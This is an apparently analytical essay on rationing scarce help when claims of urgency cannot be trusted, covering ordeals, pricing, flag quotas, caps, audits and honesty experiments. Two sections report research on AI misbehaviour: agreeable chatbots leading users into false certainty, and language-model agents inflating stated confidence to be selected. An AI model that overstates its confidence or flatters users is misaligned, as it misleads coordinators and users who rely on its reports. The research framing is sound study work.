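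Questions to a chatbot about symptoms may well follow the second pattern, since most are minor and a few are grave. Requests for a $50 refund probably don't, because $50 is worth roughly the same to most customers. A form long enough to deter most of them would therefore cancel out most of the refund's benefit for those who completed it.

An allocator often doesn't know which pattern of need it faces, and Hartline and Roughgarden offer a crude scheme for such cases. With 1,024 users and one place, the scheme picks a number at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, sets a burden that that many users would accept, and draws lots among those who accept it. On average this keeps at least 1/22 of the best possible total, however need varies, while a plain lottery guarantees only 1/1,024.

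### What recipients have left

Even an ordeal that selects perfectly can do worse than handing things out at random. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an allocator can give $1 each to two-thirds of a population that is one-third poor, one-third middle-class and one-third rich. A dollar counts for 3 if it goes to a poor person, 1 if it goes to a middle-class person and 0 if it goes to a rich person.

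Suppose one ordeal costs the poor 98 cents, the middle class 99 cents and the rich a full dollar. Only the rich stay away, so the targeting is perfect, but the recipients keep only a cent or two each. The benefit per head of population is about 0.02, compared with 0.89 for a random handout. Another ordeal costs the poor half a cent, the middle class a dollar and the rich 50 cents. It wrongly attracts the rich and misses the middle class, yet its benefit is 0.995 because the poor keep almost the whole dollar.

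In their model, an ordeal helps when its burden has a large proportional gap, close to nothing for people in need and heavy for everybody else. Its average difficulty doesn't matter, because if everyone found a form half as tiring, the allocator would have to make it twice as long to keep the same people away. For cash, *How to Allocate Money?* (Dworczak, 2025) finds that an ordeal beats an equal handout if the people who find the ordeal easiest value money at more than twice the average.

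### Paying to go first

A price can separate users as a form does, but without the waste. When help is worth 8 to routine users, charging 8 for a place keeps them away as well as the form did. The urgent users again keep 20 in total, but the other 80 goes to the service, which can return it to users or use it to hire more staff.

The natural price for jumping a queue is the harm it does to the people who are delayed. Suppose a help desk has one staff member, each case takes ten minutes, and six people are waiting, each of whom loses 10 cents per minute of delay. A newcomer who goes straight to the front saves an hour but makes the other six wait ten minutes longer, which costs them $6 in total. A newcomer with a routine claim who also loses 10 cents a minute would save $6, and so has no reason to pay $6. One with an urgent claim who loses $1 a minute would save $60 and would gladly pay. The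 desk could give the $6 to the six people who waited, so that nobody is worse off.

Willingness to pay, however, depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose half of the urgent users and half of the routine users are well off, and that urgent help is again worth 10 and routine help 1, measured by need. A well-off user would pay up to $100 for urgent help and $10 for routine help, while a poor user would pay up to $5 and $0.50. If the assistant sells the ten places to the highest bidders, five go to well-off urgent users and five to well-off routine users. The total benefit is 55, still more than the lottery's 19, but no poor user gets help, however urgent the problem. Paid tiers for stronger models have the same weakness.

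Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, turned the objection into a test of whether a market price or an equal ration for everyone is better at getting a good to those who need it most. The paper concerns goods such as counselling, medicine and legal aid, which many people think should go to those who need them, whatever their income. The test uses the variance in how much people would buy at the market price. If the variance among people with the same income is more than half the variance in the whole population, the price does better, and if it is less than half, equal rations do. Prices therefore do better when needs vary widely and incomes don't. Weitzman adds that a higher market price strengthens the case for rationing, because income then matters more. Selling priority may therefore be hardest to justify when help is very scarce.

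*Equitable screening* (2024) argues that if two people value a good equally, the poorer one will be more willing to wait for it. But it finds that waiting alone almost never produces exactly the allocation a government would consider fair. *Queues, Rations and Market* ranks queues as worse for the poor than rations but better than the market.

Adding an ordeal to a payment scheme doesn't automatically improve it. For income tax, *Screening Frontiers* (2026) shows that an ordeal helps only if it sorts people in the right direction and also makes the tax itself better at distinguishing between them. An assistant that charges for priority and also requires a long form would need a similar justification.

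### When the burden weighs most on the neediest

Hartline and Roughgarden assume that the allocator knows how much each person minds a burden. They acknowledge that the problem becomes much harder when people differ in how much they mind it and the allocator can't see those differences. Claimants do differ, for example because depression can make a short form feel impossible, and someone having a panic attack may be unable to read it.

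Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, explain how poverty can have this effect. A poor person usually loses less in wages for each hour spent applying, but the loss may hurt more if they have no savings and can't borrow. The same trip may also take them longer, because they have to walk where a richer applicant can drive. Making the trip longer doesn't necessarily improve the sorting, because another kilometre is a bigger burden for someone on foot than for someone who has already paid a bus fare. In their Indonesian trial, poorer households were more likely to apply than richer ones, but only about 60% of the very poorest did.

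If the burden is sufficiently harder on the needy than on others, the single-crossing condition fails and the ordeal selects the wrong people. In the table below, the assistant asks users to fill in the form only after provisionally offering them a place, so that nobody fills it in needlessly. If a user declines, the assistant offers the place to someone else.

| Help is worth (urgent / routine) | Form costs (urgent / routine) | Who fills it in | Total left | Lottery total |
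| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 / 1 | 1 / 1 | urgent users | 90 | 19 |
| 10 / 1 | 5 / 1 | urgent users | 50 | 19 |
| 10 / 1 | 12 / 0.6 | routine users | 4 | 19 |
| 10 / 8 | 8 / 8 | urgent users | 20 | 82 |
| 10 / 8 | 12 / 6 | routine users | 20 | 82 |

If help is worth 10 to urgent users and 1 to routine users, the form has to be more than ten times as hard for urgent users before routine users become more willing to complete it. That is a large difference, though perhaps not for someone in a crisis. If help is worth 10 and 8, the form only has to be more than 25% harder for urgent users. So ordeals fail most easily when almost everybody wants the help, which is also when they are already wasteful.

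The form can do damage even if only some urgent users struggle with it. If four of the ten are too ill to finish a form that costs the others 1, the remaining six keep 54 between them. The assistant then has four unused places and no sign that anything is wrong, because the four who gave up look just like routine users who weren't interested. An allocator that judges the form by who completes it will conclude that it works perfectly.

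### Questions, delays and menus

The easiest burden for an assistant to impose is a few more questions. Good questions satisfy single crossing fairly naturally, because someone with a real pain can easily say when it started and what makes it worse, while someone inventing it has to make up answers that fit together. The answers also help with treatment, so the effort isn't all wasted. But an AI can now write a consistent story for anybody. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a case where polished work takes weak candidates less effort with AI than it takes strong candidates by hand. In that model, strong candidates who want to stand out with the least effort rely on hard evidence as far as they can. Requiring people to describe their distress in writing may mainly test who has an AI to write for them.

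Delay is also easy to impose, but it is a poor way to separate urgent claims from routine ones. In *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, Tokarski (2025) distinguishes *tolls*, which burden people roughly equally however much they value the help, from *damages*, which make the help less valuable. Arriving hours early to queue for an appointment is a toll, while waiting a month for the appointment is a damage, which hurts a patient with an untreated injury more than one who wants a check-up.

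Suppose every user can get an instant chatbot answer worth 0.5, and the ten places are with a specialist whose help is worth 10 to urgent users and 1 to routine users like Dana. A toll of 0.5 is enough to make Dana settle for the chatbot, and the ten urgent users lose 5 in total. A delay that halves the value of seeing the specialist has the same effect on Dana, but the urgent users lose 50. Tokarski proves that with one scarce good, any scheme that uses damages is worse than some scheme that uses only tolls. In practice, asking users to spend ten minutes answering questions is a better screen than making them wait until tomorrow for a reply, at least if the urgent users can manage the questions.

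The situation changes when an assistant can offer several kinds of help, as it usually can. For example, it might offer a quick answer now or a fuller one later. If an urgent user values the quick answer at 8 and the later one at 2, while a routine user values them at 1 and 3, the urgent user will choose the quick answer and the routine user will wait. Their choices reveal who is urgent because the two groups want different things, so nobody has to suffer to prove urgency. Omar's ranking revealed which of his tasks mattered more in much the same way.

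Nichols and Zeckhauser have a similar idea for housing aid. Poor people would spend $2,000 of a $5,000 cash grant on basic housing anyway, so they lose nothing if that part arrives as basic housing. Impostors with hidden incomes live somewhere better and value the basic housing at less than $2,000. An assistant can likewise offer priority help in a form that suits an emergency, such as a five-minute call about what to do tonight, which is little use to someone who wants a long essay edited.

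Choosing one option from these menus has to mean giving up the other, or Dana will take the quick answer now and come back for the fuller one. Even then, a user who needs a full answer tonight, say to reply to an eviction notice, is poorly served by both options. Tokarski's results suggest that this is to be expected, because deliberately worse options are more likely to help the allocator when people who value one kind of help highly also value the other highly, and that the worse options still hurt the people who end up with them. A user who doesn't realise that a symptom is dangerous will choose to wait, so if the symptom sounds alarming, the assistant should probably act on that description and ignore the choice.

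### Deliberate friction in conversation

*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) proposes using a burden to work out what a user wants from a conversation. In its example, two people each tell a chatbot that they think their neighbour is watching them. One wants to examine the evidence, and the other has already decided that the neighbour is a spy and wants agreement. Their words are the same, so a chatbot built to please will agree with both. Under the proposal, the chatbot would push back when a user's certainty is growing too fast and watch how the user responds.

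Their argument again relies on single crossing. They assume that an amount F of friction reduces the first kind of user's payoff by 0.2F and the second's by 0.8F. If the conversation is worth v to both, any friction between 1.25v and 5v is acceptable to the first but too much for the second. They chose the values 0.2 and 0.8 rather than measuring them in people. When they varied the ratio between the two values, the two kinds of user still separated at a ratio of 1.5 but not at 1.2.

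In a test on simulated users, the friction moved each user's belief 30% of the way back towards even odds. Open-minded users were programmed to accept this correction, and users seeking agreement were programmed to undo 60% of it. Only 0.8% of the open-minded users ended up more than 90% certain of the false belief, against 38.7% of the users seeking agreement, a 48-fold gap. The gap depends heavily on the 60% figure, and shrank to less than twofold when that figure was set to 30%. The system also classified only 55.5% of users correctly, which is little better than chance.

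Beaumaster and Schrater then replaced the simulated chatbot with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but kept the simulated users. When they instructed the model to be highly agreeable, every conversation ended in near-certainty. Their full method, which also restores an earlier, healthier belief when a user resists, reduced this to 16.5% of conversations. Those figures count every noncommittal reply as agreement. With such replies counted as neutral, the method reduced the share from 55.8% to 37.0%, and a simpler version of the friction did better. Without the instructions to be agreeable, GPT-4o hardly ever led users into false certainty.

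A chatbot can't reset a real person's beliefs or measure them directly as a probability. It would have to argue or ask questions, and nobody yet knows whether people who want agreement find that four times as unpleasant, or whether they would move to a more agreeable chatbot. The proposal also differs from an ordeal because it is meant to find the users who can't stand the friction, who are the ones in danger, so that the chatbot can help them. A service that gave human counsellors to the users who put up with the same friction would turn away the users in danger.

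## How limits and audits can discipline claims

Forms and waits burden every honest user who asks for help. An allocator may not need them if it deals with the same people repeatedly or can check some of what they say. It can instead limit how often each person claims urgency, limit how much help anyone gets, or check a few claims and penalise the false ones.

### One flag for ten requests

Suppose the 100 users each make ten requests over a year, and each request has a one-in-ten chance of being urgent, independently of the others. The assistant can give priority to 100 of the 1,000 requests, and priority is again worth 10 for an urgent request and 1 for a routine one. The assistant gives each user one urgent flag for the year and honours every flag without asking questions.

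Dana can still flag a routine request, but then she will have no flag left for an urgent one. Her best plan is to save the flag for an urgent request, and to use it on a routine one only if she reaches her tenth request without needing it. About 35% of users will have no urgent request all year and will use their flags on routine ones, while the other 65% will use theirs on something urgent. The average flag is then worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 1, or about 6.9, compared with 1.9 for a place in a lottery.

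About 35% of urgent requests still go unflagged, because a quarter of users have two or more. Larger budgets help, since the share of requests that are urgent varies less between users when each makes many requests. Users can flag 88% of their urgent requests with ten flags for 100 requests, and 96% with 100 flags for 1,000.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version of this result. In their example, two people vote on whether to do a or b, and each may care a little or a lot about the outcome. With a single vote, a tie has to be settled by a coin toss, because anyone asked how much they care would say "a lot". With two votes, the organiser can ask each person which decision they care about more, and people have the same reason to answer honestly as Omar had when he ranked his two requests. With many votes, each person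 must report every strength of feeling as often as it occurs on average, so they can lie only by swapping reports between decisions, which is as self-defeating as a false ranking. As the number of linked decisions grows, the share of lies falls towards zero and the results approach those of an allocator who knows everyone's preferences. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the original paper, but the main result still holds.

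An early version of the idea concerned claims of hardship. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Robert Townsend with showing in 1982 that an insurer who repeatedly insures someone with an uncertain income can come close to the ideal arrangement by limiting how often that person may report a bad period.

Users make a limited number of requests, so it matters how well such quotas work with only a few. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) derives a guarantee on the errors a quota makes over a finite number of decisions, and shows that no rule without payments can improve on it. The paper also measures how sensitive quotas are to a wrong estimate of how common each type is. In the example above, an assistant that gave out two flags instead of one would cover 92% of urgent requests, but would need twice as many places, and users would use more than half of the flags on routine requests.

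A quota also stays the same however eloquent the claims are. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) finds that fixing in advance how often to take each action can be the best policy for a decision-maker who doesn't know the persuader's motives or abilities. In its example, a chief executive decides in advance to dismiss 10% of a division, and the manager's evaluations determine only who is dismissed.

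### Where flags fail

The flag works because urgent requests are spread evenly among users. Suppose instead that ten users are chronically ill and all their requests are urgent, while the other 90 users have none. One request in ten is still urgent overall, but ten flags go to urgent requests and 90 to routine ones, for a total of 190 from 100 places, the same as a lottery would achieve. The ill users get priority for only one in ten of their urgent requests.

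Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that the decisions are independent and that the allocator knows how common each type is. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) drops both assumptions and finds that linking decisions doesn't help an allocator who knows nothing about the joint distribution of the underlying states and wants to guard against the worst case. An assistant usually knows something, such as that most people don't have emergencies every week, so flags can still help, though it should expect them to fail people who do have emergencies that often.

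A flag from a one-time visitor is also no more informative than the word "urgent", because a visitor with no later request to save the flag for will use it on anything. An assistant could give out flags only after a few ordinary requests, but then someone whose first message is about chest pain wouldn't have one. A user who opens ten accounts also gets ten flags. Tying flags to an identity document would prevent this, but it might keep away people who don't want their name attached to what they say about their mental health.

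Any decent service would respond to a message about chest pain from someone who has no flag left. Once users know this, they have a reason to claim chest pain even when they don't have it. Flags are therefore safest for rationing help that people can go without and not be seriously harmed.

An *artificial currency* is a more flexible budget. Each person gets tokens that have no outside use, and bids more of them for the things that matter most. Feeding America, a network of US food banks, lets its members bid for donated food with such tokens. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes can save its tokens for cereal, and nobody at headquarters has to judge its account of what it needs. The network gives more tokens to food banks that serve more poor people, which partly solves the problem of chronic need. It can do this because it can estimate poverty in an area without relying on the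 food bank's word. An assistant rarely has a similar independent measure of an individual's need.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) counts the food-bank system and a similar one for university courses as practical successes. But it points out that setting the budgets in such designs requires knowing how people's needs are distributed. Past claims are a poor guide to this if people had a reason to exaggerate them.

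### Caps on how much anyone gets

Some help can be given in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose a clinic has 60 minutes of a nurse's time for five callers, who need 5, 5, 10, 10 and 40 minutes, or 70 in total. If the clinic gives everyone six-sevenths of what they request, a caller who needs and asks for 10 minutes gets less than 9, and so has a reason to ask for more. If the clinic instead caps each caller at 30 minutes, it removes that reason. Four callers get exactly what they ask for, and the fifth gets 30 minutes whether they ask for 40 or 400.

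The clinic could choose 30 because it heard from all five callers first. An allocator usually has to serve people as they arrive, without knowing what later arrivals will need. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on health facilities to report their own needs. The US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed.

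Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani study this problem in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*. A claimant who needs an amount d and gets x has the payoff

min(x, d) − α × max(x − d, 0).

Each unit up to the claimant's need adds 1 to the value of the allocation, and each unit beyond it subtracts α, perhaps because someone has to store it. If α is 0.5 and a hospital needs 10 crates, then 14 crates are worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8, the same as 8 crates.

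They prove that a rule without randomness makes honest reporting the best choice exactly when it works like a menu. The allocator decides which amounts are available, and each claimant gets the one that best suits their reported need. Suppose the menu offers only 10 or 30 minutes. With α = 1, callers prefer 30 minutes if they need more than 20. With α = 4, they switch at 26, because excess bothers them more. In general, if the menu offers v and u but nothing in between, the switch comes at (v + αu)/(1 + α). The simplest menu is a cap, which makes every amount up to a limit available.

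Their planner weighs the current claimant's fill rate, the fraction of that claimant's need that it meets, against the fill rates it expects to achieve for later claimants. With two claimants in sequence, a cap is the best truthful rule if α is small enough. If large needs are at least as common as small ones, any α up to 1 is small enough.

When excess does a lot of harm, a menu with a gap can do better than a cap. In their example, α is 10 and the second claimant probably needs a lot. The best cap, about 0.169, gives an objective value of about 0.35. A menu of every amount up to 0.071, plus the single amount 0.176, gives 0.37. Someone who needs 0.1 chooses 0.071 because 0.176 would be far too much, and the planner saves the difference for the second claimant.

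They also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three claimants each, comparing a planner whose claimants were honest with one who used the same rule on claimants who misreported whenever it benefited them. The loss from misreporting averaged 36.4% when supply was 40% of expected need, and 34.0% when it was 60%. When supply was very low, the planner's rule already limited everyone, and when it was plentiful, claimants could get all they needed by telling the truth. Switching to the best truthful rule recovered part of the loss. The average gains reported for particular combinations of settings, across all supply levels, range from about 8% to 12%.

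Caps don't keep refund claims honest, because customers always prefer more. If the limit is $50, everyone will claim $50 and receive the same amount. A cap also makes those with the greatest need, like the caller who needed 40 minutes, bear the whole shortage. It doesn't correct understated needs either, so a caller who needs 40 minutes but asks for five will get five.

### Checking before the help goes out

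Economists use the term *costly verification* for settings where an allocator can learn the truth by spending resources. The allocator must then decide which claims to check. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best rule for an allocator who has one item to give, cannot use payments, and can run checks that always reveal the truth.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last appointment of the day. Each one's urgency is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each check reduces the clinic's benefit by 0.08 on the same scale. If the clinic always checked the higher claim and turned away liars, both would tell the truth, but the clinic would waste checks on days when neither case was urgent. Under the best rule, the clinic names one of them, say Ana, as the *favoured agent* in advance. If Ben reports an urgency below 0.4, Ana gets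 the appointment without a check. If he reports more than 0.4, the clinic checks whoever made the higher claim and gives them the appointment if the claim is true.

Ben gains nothing by exaggerating, because he gets the appointment only if he passes a check. If his claim is low, Ana gets the appointment whatever she says. If his claim is high, she also has to pass a check to get it. Under this rule, the average benefit after the clinic pays for checks is 0.61, compared with 0.59 if it checks every time and 0.50 if it never checks.

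The clinic can give Ana the appointment without checking her urgency, which is worth 0.5 on average. Or it can check, at a loss of 0.08, and give the appointment to whichever of Ana and Ben is more urgent. The threshold is 0.4 because the two options are equally good when Ben's urgency is at that level.

All else being equal, the best person to favour in this model is the one whose claim is hardest to check. The difficulty of checking a feeling is therefore a reason to give someone the benefit of the doubt, but that doesn't help them much. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured agent is very hard to check and has an average value of 1, while a rival who is easy to check has a value between 0.99 and 1.99. The favoured agent wins only slightly more than 1% of the time, because the rival can nearly always prove a value above that average. Someone in despair may lose in the same way to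 people who can prove a fever with a thermometer. The rule also gives people a reason to make their claims harder to check, if that would make them the favoured agent.

### When the help can't be taken back

An allocator can often check a claim only after it has helped the person who made it. A nurse can't take back half an hour spent on a patient who exaggerated, and a college that discovers a false application can withdraw only the part of a scholarship it has not yet paid. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies an allocator that always learns the truth about the recipient afterwards but can destroy only a fraction c of what the recipient received.

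Giving the prize to whoever makes the highest claim then fails completely. Someone with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so they claim the maximum and accept that they may keep only part of the prize. People with middling values then have to do the same, and so does everyone else.

To keep people honest, the assistant must give every truthful claimant at least (1 − c) times the chance that the best claim would bring, where c is the share of a place's value that it can take back. If it can take back half the value in the example with 100 users and ten places, routine users who report truthfully must have at least half the chance that urgent users have. Routine users then get a place about 9% of the time and urgent users about 18%, for a total value of 26, only 7 more than the lottery. The total rises to 57 if the assistant can take back 90% of the value, and to 93 if it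 can take back 99%.

When there are many claimants, the best rule in this model shortlists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, adds a random fraction of the others, and draws the winner by lot. Claimants with lower need have a reason to admit it because they might still make the shortlist.

### How many claims to audit

An assistant can do much better if a liar stands to lose more than the place itself, for instance by losing access to priority help for some time. Suppose a false claim gains Dana 1 if nobody checks it. If the assistant checks it and finds it false, she doesn't get the place and also loses F. If the assistant audits a random fraction q of urgent claims, a lie brings her (1 − q) × 1 − q × F on average. This is no better than zero when

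q ≥ 1/(1 + F).

With F = 4, the assistant has to audit 20% of claims. If only the ten urgent users then claim urgency, it audits two of them on average, and the total rises from 19 to 100 before subtracting the effort spent on audits. Auditing is worthwhile as long as each audit reduces that total by less than about 40.

The formula also shows why limited penalties are so weak. If a liar keeps half the value of the place even when caught, F is −0.5 and the required audit rate is 200%, so even auditing every claim would not be enough.

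Once audits deter lying, they find no liars, and a manager looking for savings may well propose to stop them. Dana would then have a reason to lie again, so the assistant has to commit to auditing people even when it believes them.

Suppose audits wrongly reject 10% of the honest claimants they check, perhaps because those people have lost a letter or describe their symptoms badly. An urgent user who fails loses a place worth 10 and incurs the penalty of 4. With 20% of claims audited, the expected loss for each honest claimant is 0.2 × 0.1 × 14 = 0.28. That is small next to the 10 they stand to gain, and less than the burden of 1 that the tedious form imposed on each of them. But the whole loss falls on an average of two in every 100 honest claimants, who lose 14 each and are marked as liars.

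Heavier penalties allow fewer audits, which reduces the average loss to honest users but concentrates it on fewer of them. With a penalty of F = 99, the assistant needs to audit only 1% of claims, and an honest user's expected loss falls to 0.11, but one honest user in a thousand loses 109. An allocator that considers only average loss will prefer the heavier penalty despite these rare, large losses.

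Audits can also miss false claims. If they catch only half of those they examine, the assistant has to audit 40% of claims instead of 20%, which doubles honest users' expected loss to 0.56. People who find it hardest to document their lives will also fail audits more than 10% of the time. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that being checked doesn't burden the claimant, but having to prove that you had a panic attack last night is an ordeal.

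Dai and colleagues show that an allocator may need very few audits if it deals with the same people for long enough. In their model, the allocator gives one resource to one of several agents in each round, without knowing how the agents' needs are distributed. It can audit the winner only afterwards and cannot take anything back or impose a fine, so it penalises liars through its decisions in later rounds. Their rule keeps the total loss of value below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The number of audits grows only logarithmically, so doubling the number of rounds adds a fixed number to the bound on audits. Versions of the rule also work when audits are noisy or agents can distort them.

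The bound on audits also grows with the cube of the number of agents, so the result is more useful for a hospital that shares a scanner among five departments than for a chatbot with a million users, many of whom will never return.

### Asking other people

Agencies that hold tax or medical records can sometimes use them instead of a claimant's word, and some aid programmes ask neighbours which households are poorest. Two other methods are meant to reward honesty even when nobody knows the truth.

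Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. Suppose two people eat at the same restaurant, and a website pays each according to how well their review predicts the other's. Someone who had a bad meal should expect the other person to have had one too, so an honest review is the best prediction. The method requires two people with information about the same thing, but only Dana has information about her panic, and another user's panic is almost no evidence of hers.

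Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, is designed for subjective questions. Each person gives their own answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a higher score. People who feel desperate tend to think despair is more common than others think it is. They should therefore expect "desperate" to be more common than predicted, so answering honestly gives them the best expected score.

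This might help a service estimate how many of its users are desperate, but it is much less useful for deciding which of them gets a counsellor. To deter Dana from lying, the score would have to matter more to her than the counselling place she could get by doing so, and stakes that high would hurt honest people whose answers happened to be less common than predicted.

An allocator can also compare a user's record with everyone else's. Dai and colleagues point out that this can expose misreporting when all agents' needs follow the same distribution, but not when the distributions differ. A user who reports six emergencies in ten requests, when most people report one, may be lying or very ill.

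### Auditing AI agents that compete for attention

AI agents also compete for scarce attention by describing themselves. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents searched the web for each of 200 queries, and each stated how likely its result was to be relevant. A coordinator used only the two results with the highest stated confidence.

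Agents told that being chosen would earn them a reward raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff this way, 95.8% did. Adding a score for accuracy reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The accuracy score falls by the square of the exaggeration, so an agent just below the cutoff can overstate by 0.1, lose only 0.01, and gain the whole value of a slot.

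Their remedy has four parts. The platform deducts the value of being chosen, so that a slot is no longer a reward in itself. It charges each agent for the value lost by any agents it displaces. It checks a random sample of results, including ones it didn't use, and rewards chosen agents whose results prove relevant. It also scores how accurate the stated confidence was in the sampled cases. If the platform checks one result in ten, it multiplies the rewards by ten, so the average incentive stays the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that honesty is then the single best policy for an agent that maximises its expected reward, whatever the others report.

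The agents in this test had a tool that calculated the expected reward for every possible report, but they chose which report to give. "Average gap" is the average difference between an agent's report and the belief it had formed beforehand.

| Rule | Average gap | Crossed the cutoff | Chose the right agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Deduction and accuracy score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
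| All four parts | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The simpler rule in the middle row therefore did better on two of the three measures. The full rule did better when agents calculated their rewards imprecisely. In simulations with some noise, agents changed the allocation by mistake 11.2% of the time under the full rule and 18.6% under the simpler one. Both rules depend heavily on the platform knowing what a slot is worth to an agent. When the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the full rule chose the right agents only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule about 15%.

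Rare checks also make the rewards erratic. In the web task, giving each result a 10% chance of being checked made the variance of the rewards 15 times as high as checking every result. In a second task, about faulty databases, it was 30 times as high. This wouldn't matter to an agent that cares only about its average reward, but a person would probably mind. Human claimants would also need rewards they value, whereas the agents worked for points.

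The method suits agents that file support tickets for their users, because an engineer can find out later whether a server really was down.

### Feelings that leave no trace

An auditor cannot check whether a user was desperate last night if the feeling passed by morning and left no trace in writing or in anyone's memory. The auditor can accept every such claim, which lets Dana make a false one safely, or treat the lack of evidence as proof of a lie, even when the claim is true.

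The second policy does deter Dana. With audits of 20% and a penalty of 4, her expected gain from claiming despair is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Someone who really is desperate still gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. But these audits work only by making every claim risky and relying on desperate people to value the help more, as an ordeal does. Each honest user loses 2.8 on average, ten times as much as before and nearly three times the burden of the tedious form. On average, the assistant turns away two in ten honest users and penalises them for lying.

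A flag works equally well for despair and for a deadline, because nobody checks the claim. But one flag a year does little for someone who feels desperate every week.

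## Laboratory experiments on honest reporting to people and machines

Dana, the routine user in the earlier examples, lies whenever lying benefits her. In laboratory experiments, many people in her position tell the truth, and the others often lie less than they could.

The usual test is a *reporting game*. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers earn more money. Nobody can check an individual report, but the researchers know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much a group has lied. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews experiments in which the share of completely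 honest participants usually ranged from 40% to nearly 70%.

People also reveal more than theory predicts in Crawford and Sobel's game, where a biased sender describes the true state to a receiver. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had people play it for money in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). As predicted, messages conveyed less when the bias was larger. But senders still revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have.

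These results support Kartik's assumption that people dislike lying in itself, apart from its consequences. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Wanting to look honest depends on having an audience, and people may not see an AI assistant as one.

The sums in these games are small, although Abeler and colleagues found that people lied about as much when they could gain around $50 as when they could gain a few cents. That finding is useful for refunds, but an early scan may be worth far more than $50 to a patient. Participants also know what they rolled and have no feelings about it, whereas a claimant may be frightened and unsure how serious a symptom is.

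Honesty in the laboratory predicts honesty outside it to some extent. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) lists studies in which coin-tossing tasks predicted who would break prison rules, miss work, travel without a ticket or adulterate milk. The tasks can identify less honest people, but they don't measure how often people in pain exaggerate.

### A person or a machine on the line

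Maréchal and colleagues ran two experiments with 848 people in all. In the first, 468 students in Zurich each flipped a coin ten times, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning flip they reported. The researchers randomly assigned them to report to a person or to a machine. The students gave only "heads" or "tails" for each flip and knew that no questions would follow. The researchers knew the students' names in every condition.

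Honest reports should contain 50% wins on average. If a group reports a share p of wins, the researchers estimate that its members reported a fraction 2p − 1 of their losing flips as wins. For a group that reports 62% wins, the estimate is 24%.

| How students reported | Number of students | Losing flips reported as wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice call with a person | 152 | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 86 | 11.8% |
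| Call answered by a recorded human voice | 69 | 20.2% |
| Online form | 161 | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call with a person. Speaking rather than typing doesn't explain the difference, because cheating in a text chat with a person was not significantly different from cheating on a call, and students cheated no less with a recording of the experimenter's voice than on the form. Maréchal and colleagues ran the call and the form in two successive years and got nearly the same results both times.

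A losing flip is reasonably comparable to a routine request, since in both cases one false word brings the reward. If the 90 routine users in the earlier example falsely claimed urgency at these rates, the ten places would yield a value of about 63 if users reported to a person and about 39 if they filled in a form. Both figures are well above the 19 from a lottery, but the form would yield over a third less than the person.

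The estimate assumes that nobody reports fewer wins than they had. That is reasonable for coin tosses, but claimants do understate their needs, and in an average their understatements would offset other people's exaggerations.

Reporting to a person seems to have made a difference because students avoided claims the person would find hard to believe. They reported six or seven wins, a moderately lucky result, equally often to people and to machines, and more often than chance would produce. But 20.9% of those reporting to a machine claimed eight or more wins, compared with 8.4% of those reporting to a person and 5.5% expected by chance. In a separate survey, 156 people who imagined taking part said they would care much less about the impression they made on the recorded voice than on a live experimenter.

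Fear of getting caught explains the results less well. If it were the reason, cautious students should have cheated less, especially when talking to a person, but they didn't. Students also knew in every condition that an experimenter would handle their payment, yet they were less honest on the form than on the phone. Telling people that staff may later read their request might therefore do less to keep them honest than having a member of staff take it, though the experiment didn't test such a notice.

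### Choosing whom to tell

In the second experiment, 380 new students reported ten flips on an online form and then chose how to report another ten. About half chose a call and half the form. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could use this choice to target audits at customers who avoid talking to a person.

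The form would be a weak screen for cheats. On the fitted trend, about 65% of students who claimed ten wins would choose it, against about 46% of those who claimed five. Suppose one user in five is an outright cheat, and that cheats choose the form at the first rate and honest users at the second. If the firm audited people who chose the form, about 74% of the audits would fall on honest users, compared with 80% if it picked users at random.

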